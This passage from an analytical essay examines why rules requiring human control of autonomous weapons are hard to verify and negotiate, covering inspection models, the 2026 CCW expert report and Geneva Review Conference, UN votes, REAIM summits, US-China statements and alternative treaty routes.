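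Governments may also be reluctant to demand an inquiry. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to request inspections of suspected sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no such inspection has ever taken place. Even clear evidence of a breach may not lead to action. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Altmann expects states to hand over sealed records months or possibly a year after an attack, and slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

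### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspectors would learn about more than cheating. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain the rarity, they argue, since states could let inspectors look everywhere. An inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

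In a simplified example, a state gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 15 if inspectors catch it, so it will comply if the chance of detection is above 40%. Suppose that inspections with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would also show its rival how to defeat its forces. The two states can then agree on inspections with a chance of detection between 40% and 50%. If the gain from cheating rises to 30, the chance of detection has to be above 67%, and no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

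If inspections revealed only cheating, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was. Their historical cases give the argument some support. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could monitor through spying alone.

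Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between verification and secrecy to be worst when a weapon is small, quick to deploy, similar to things that are allowed and kept among other military secrets. Targeting software has all these features. The code that shows whether a drone can attack without approval may also reveal how the drone recognizes a tank, which decoys fool it and how it navigates under jamming. An enemy could use that information to protect its tanks.

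Sealed records and Mittelsteadt's narrow inspections are both meant to expose cheating without exposing these secrets. Delaying a record's release makes its tactical information less useful, since the truck and the operator will have moved. But the army may keep using the same camera and software for years, and old video could reveal their weaknesses. States may also refuse these measures for broader reasons, since SIPRI reports that many are increasingly unwilling to accept transparency measures they think could help adversaries.

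### What researchers have tested

In 2024 Altmann wrote that the sealed-record scheme still needed to be developed and tested, and that researchers needed to study cheating systematically. Some of the relevant technology has been tested on ordinary AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which concerns large-scale AI rather than weapons, cites a test in which it took 803 seconds to prove mathematically that a particular language model had produced a particular result.

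That is far too slow for a drone in flight, but fast enough for an inquiry months later. At the same speed, one processor could produce proofs for 1,000 attacks in about nine days. Proofs for a small drone's software would probably take less time than proofs for a language model. The proof would help establish which software analysed the picture, but not whether a person then approved the attack.

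Together with the test of sealed logs, this suggests that parts of the scheme could work, but it is weak evidence about an army that wants to cheat. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that methods for explaining how an AI model works internally are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

### A rule without inspectors

The lack of a good test may matter less than it seems. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile, but Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect several bans without compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers.

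Those bans are imperfect comparisons, because armies gain little from breaking them and a doctor who treats the victims may see evidence of the forbidden weapon. A wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a drone with an operator. A human-control rule is more like the duty to weigh civilian harm before an attack, because compliance with either depends on what somebody knew and decided. That duty still shapes training, planning and legal advice in armies that take it seriously, although outsiders often can't tell whether a commander obeyed it.

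Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, offered a practical standard for verification, which Mittelsteadt quotes. The other side must be able to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the cheat its benefit. One unit that secretly changes its software would probably not matter much by this standard. A whole army that relied on autonomous attacks would need trials, training and written orders that thousands of people would know about. Large-scale cheating would therefore probably become known eventually, but perhaps only after the war had started.

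Without verification, the rule would depend on commanders who want to keep control of their weapons, on soldiers who refuse illegal orders or report them, and on governments that fear retaliation or the loss of foreign support. Gubrud and Altmann would make refusing and reporting such orders a legal duty. A soldier in a country with independent courts and newspapers could fulfil that duty at some risk, while one in a police state might disappear. An unverified rule would therefore restrain open societies more than closed ones. Closed states, whose compliance most needs checking, also have the strongest reasons to refuse inspections because they have more secrets to lose.

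## The attempt to negotiate universal principles

A closed state can refuse inspections, and in the main talks on autonomous weapons it can also block the rule itself. These talks take place under the CCW, whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a decision. If each party were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that none objected would be about 28%.

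### Ten years of talks and three votes

The parties first discussed the subject at an informal meeting in 2014, and a formal group of government experts has met since 2017. Their proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) describes the non-binding guidelines that the United States proposed as a compromise.

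In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The phrase left open what the instrument would be and whether anyone would negotiate it, but the United States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

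No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which has voted on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. These are the counts in its First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
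| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |

A vote for one of these resolutions was not a vote for a treaty, though campaigners often cite the majorities. The resolutions asked for reports, consultations and progress in the CCW, and the United States supported the first two resolutions while opposing binding rules. Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were among the states that abstained in 2024. They may have feared that restrictions would limit their defence against Russia, or they may only have wanted to keep the subject in the CCW.

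### The experts' text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Le Poidevin (2026) was still reporting that day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that it might fail. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the CCW parties a week later and called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

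The group had at last agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In August the ICRC warned states not to weaken or narrow the definition. The American delegate later said agreement on one had "long eluded us". But the chair issued a statement on how to interpret the definition, which suggests that delegates expected to argue about what it covers.

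The report also requires "control and human judgment" when these weapons are used, so that armed forces comply with the law. Italy's delegate explained that people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a Harpy's search area before launch could reasonably claim to control it indirectly, so the text seems closer to a preset-limits rule than to an approval rule.

Delegates listed a good deal that had disappeared from earlier drafts:

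- the need for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and for their use to be traceable
- a new legal review after a force modifies a weapon
- human authorization of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- clear language against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit
- ethical considerations

The Washington Post also reported that a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI was deleted. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the newspaper found that the United States and Russia had forced the cuts. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, cites the same report as saying that the changes took about 15 hours in a closed meeting. The US and Russian delegations each brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

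Austria publicly blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes. The American delegate said the group had needed more time on some issues, including when to review modified weapons. Both accounts can be true, because under a consensus rule the group must drop any wording that a state still opposes when time runs out.

Fear of military disadvantage explains some of these cuts better than others. Human review of targets can slow an attack and needs a radio link. Repeated legal reviews could delay new software in a war where engineers change it every few weeks. But recording who ordered an attack would not slow it, and commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. A government might still oppose such requirements because it dislikes outside scrutiny or thinks vague words like "predictable" would cause endless disputes.

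The surviving text would put almost no army at a disadvantage, since armies already say they do most of what it would require. The ICRC complained that the report restates general principles without giving developers and soldiers the specific guidance they need. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

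### Six days in Geneva

At their Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the parties had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. A clear majority supported a slower proposal for a binding protocol by 2028.

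The United States proposed that the expert group work for another five years on a non-binding instrument. It gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes at length.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The parties cancelled some formal meetings and talked informally instead. Russia had given some warning in September, when its delegate told the opening session of the preparatory meeting that observers must not make accusations against states, according to a United Nations transcript.

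The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his record of the wording is specific:

| When | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
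| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
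| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The 2:00 version no longer included a promise of binding rules, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The parties adopted the final version before dawn. They will meet in 2027, and the expert group is to report in 2028.

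Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) confirms the outline. Diplomats told Reuters that negotiators had argued for hours over a few words. Reuters also reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

The verb may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva decision specifies only "an instrument", which could mean anything from a treaty to a list of good practices.

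### Progress or failure?

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, told reporters the deal was a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks and that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it significant but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

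Campaigners considered the talks a failure. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that states had put off the problem for two more years. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding treaty puts civilians at risk. Foulkes (2026) also reported in *Killer robots* that the talks had failed to deliver binding rules.

The optimists and pessimists largely agree about what happened. The optimists compare the decision with the 2023 mandate, which allowed the experts only to list elements of an instrument. The experts may now write the instrument itself, which is a small advance. The pessimists compare the decision with the binding protocol that a majority had wanted a few days earlier, and with Guterres's deadline, which states will miss by at least two years.

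The optimists have some precedent on their side. In 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, without specifying its legal form, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But the protocol dealt mostly with clearing up after a war, so it required states to give up few weapons. The parties last banned a weapon in 1995, when they agreed to prohibit blinding lasers.

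The majority understandably accepted the weak text rather than end with no deal. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from the last day. Everyone knew that the majority feared having no deal more than Russia did, so Russia could wait.

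The decision changes nothing yet for a government that fears an unrestrained rival. No state accepted a new limit in Geneva, and any state that opposes a limit in 2028 can block it.

### The reasons governments give

The size of the majority depends on what one counts. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, while Reuters puts the number at around 100. In an August 2026 paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Only 66 of those states were CCW parties, or 52% of the CCW's 128 parties.

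Governments explained their positions at the September meeting, and the American paper of November adds more detail.

| What the state wants | States | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations on a binding protocol | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, South Africa and others | Technology is outrunning the talks, and common rules would make the law clearer and protect victims |
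| A compromise or more expert work | France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Technical questions remain, and rules need the support of the major powers |
| A non-binding text | United States | Existing law applies, guidelines are easier to update, and autonomy can reduce harm to civilians |
| No additional restrictions | Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of control |
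| A mandate that everyone accepts | China | Rules should keep developing within the CCW |

Twenty-six states spoke at that session, and none said that a rule would put its own forces at a disadvantage. India came fairly close when its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities". Japan asked for a balance between humanitarian and security considerations. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most able to build and use the weapons. Singapore's argument is about whether the treaty would work, although a small country with large neighbours may also have its own safety in mind.

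One session is a small sample, and diplomats have good reasons not to make the argument. A delegate who says a rule would weaken his army implies that his army plans to do what the rule forbids. Officials and reporters are more open elsewhere. Breaking Defense (2023) summarized the American position, in the reporter's words rather than the State Department's, as a fear that a treaty would hobble "those countries that actually comply". American diplomats have made a similar case against fixed standards, and the Dutch defence minister has spoken of a prisoner's dilemma.

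The American working paper came close to the argument once, when it said that non-binding rules would avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to the countries that ratify a treaty. But a non-binding text leaves a similar gap between states that follow it and states that don't. The advantage for a worried government is that the government can stop following the text as soon as a rival does.

The United States opposed a binding protocol that would have been negotiated with Russia and China, which suggests that unequal obligations were not its main concern. It may doubt that Russia would comply or that anyone could verify compliance, which would be consistent with a fear of disadvantage. It may also want the weapons for itself, and the Associated Press reported that both Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them. Another possible motive is protecting civilians, given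 the paper's claim that appropriate use of autonomy can reduce the risks to them. If that claim is right, a restriction could harm civilians even if every state obeyed it.

A country's location is another clue to what its diplomats leave out. None of the seven states that proposed a one-year deadline borders Russia or China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States. Most of those countries have a hostile or powerful neighbour.

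They also have substantial arms industries, so the pattern has more than one explanation. Norway doesn't fit the pattern. It borders Russia, yet in September it called for a negotiating mandate and wanted a binding instrument among the aims. Fear of a rival is probably one reason for the resistance, but it doesn't force a government to resist.

In step 3 of the original argument, scrupulous states would accept a rule and unscrupulous ones would refuse it. But in Geneva, several democracies with published standards for military AI resisted a treaty, as Russia did, which makes it harder to say which states the treaty would handicap for their scruples.

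### Summits and leaders

Governments have also tried the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which invite states to endorse non-binding principles. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present initially signed a commitment to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. Neither the United States nor China signed.

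About 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The fall to 35 may mean that governments back away as principles become more concrete. But the US government had also changed between the summits, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the wording.

In direct talks between the United States and China in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Two summits in late 2026 covered broader subjects, but their results were no more precise. After the first, in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

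After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

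Even if Bessent described it accurately, the agreement would not settle much. A general who orders a swarm to attack a city district is "involved" in a military decision, whether or not anyone approves the swarm's targets. Without an agreed text, neither government could point to wording that showed the other had violated the agreement. The statements are still a useful sign that neither leader wants to defend uncontrolled weapons in public. The incident channel could do more, because either side could use it to explain an accidental attack before the other retaliated.

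The newest proposal is Britain's. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham suggested that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

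The G20 has the right members for this purpose, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Turkey, though not Israel, Iran or Ukraine. Its declarations aren't binding, however. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, so the compact would need a separate passage on weapons to affect how armies use drones. Negotiating that passage could be awkward for Britain if, as the EU diplomats said, it was resisting binding rules on those weapons nine days earlier.

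### A treaty without the CCW

Løvold concluded that states that want strong rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, and Reuters reported that some former military officials also thought states should prepare to do so. A group of willing states could write its own treaty, as opponents of landmines did, or work through the UN General Assembly.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows how the second route works. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not, and the United States never ratified it.

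In September, Panama suggested the less drastic step of using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Talks could then start over one state's objection, but the conference would probably work by consensus, so that state could still block the result.

Some governments that want rules oppose leaving the CCW. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September that splitting the work among several forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India made similar points. The objection is strongest if the CCW might still produce a result, and the mandate that Russia accepted in November allows the CCW's defenders to argue until 2028 that it might. The weak outcome could therefore also delay efforts in other forums.

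These are the main routes, compared by what would matter to a government that fears its rivals:

| Route | Who would take part | What they would accept | Binding? | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate to 2028 | 128 parties | Not yet decided | Left open | All three, each with a veto |
| REAIM principles | 35 states at first | Human responsibility, testing, clear chains of command | No | None signed |
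| US–China statements | Two states | Human involvement in military decisions, on the American account | No | Russia absent |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks for AI in general | Probably not | All three could join |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Willing states | Probably bans on some weapons and limits on others | Yes | Probably none at first |

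### Strong rules or full membership

To address the fear of disadvantage, an agreement would have to include the feared rival, require it to give up something of military value, and give others some chance of detecting cheating. None of these routes does all three. Those that include Russia, China and the United States have so far required very little of them, and the one most likely to require a lot would probably begin without them.

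At the 2025 expert talks, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the subject "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The September text reached consensus, but at least in Austria's view its quality suffered.

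Suppose a strict treaty would prevent 40% of wrongful drone attacks by its members, who carry out 20% of all such attacks. Suppose also that a weak text accepted by every state would prevent 5% of all wrongful drone attacks. The strict treaty would prevent 8% of the total and so protect more people. This would hold as long as its members carried out more than an eighth of the attacks.

The example does not consider which states would be disadvantaged. The weak text barely restricts any army, so it creates no disadvantage. Members of the strict treaty may lose battles to rivals who never signed, and a member that falls behind its rivals may leave, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine ban. States far from any dangerous rival can join the strict treaty at little risk, but they are also the least likely to use drones to kill anyone.

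Governments can easily agree on universal principles because each can interpret the wording in its own way. Russia told the September meeting that human control was "an important element" in complying with the law, but that each state should decide how to exercise it. A Russian general and an American general could both sign such a principle without changing any orders. If it required a person to approve each attack on people, both would have to examine what their weapons do.

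Some proposals try to avoid choosing between broad participation and strict rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Switzerland and Norway were open to something similar. The binding part could contain whatever the major powers will accept, while willing states commit to more. This would at least prevent the most reluctant state from setting the limit for everyone. But states that followed the stricter part would still be vulnerable to those that didn't.

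The American and Indian idea of exchanging information on national practice is more modest. It could reassure two governments that would each keep people in control if the other did. But a government that intends to delegate control to machines anyway could use the exchange to learn where the others are weak.

States could also write the condition into the treaty, so that it takes effect only once the powers they worry about have ratified it. No member would then be bound before its rivals, as step 5 of the original argument requires. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a clause like this, which names 44 states that must all ratify. Thirty years later it has still not taken effect, because it lacks ratification from several of them, including the United States, Russia and China.
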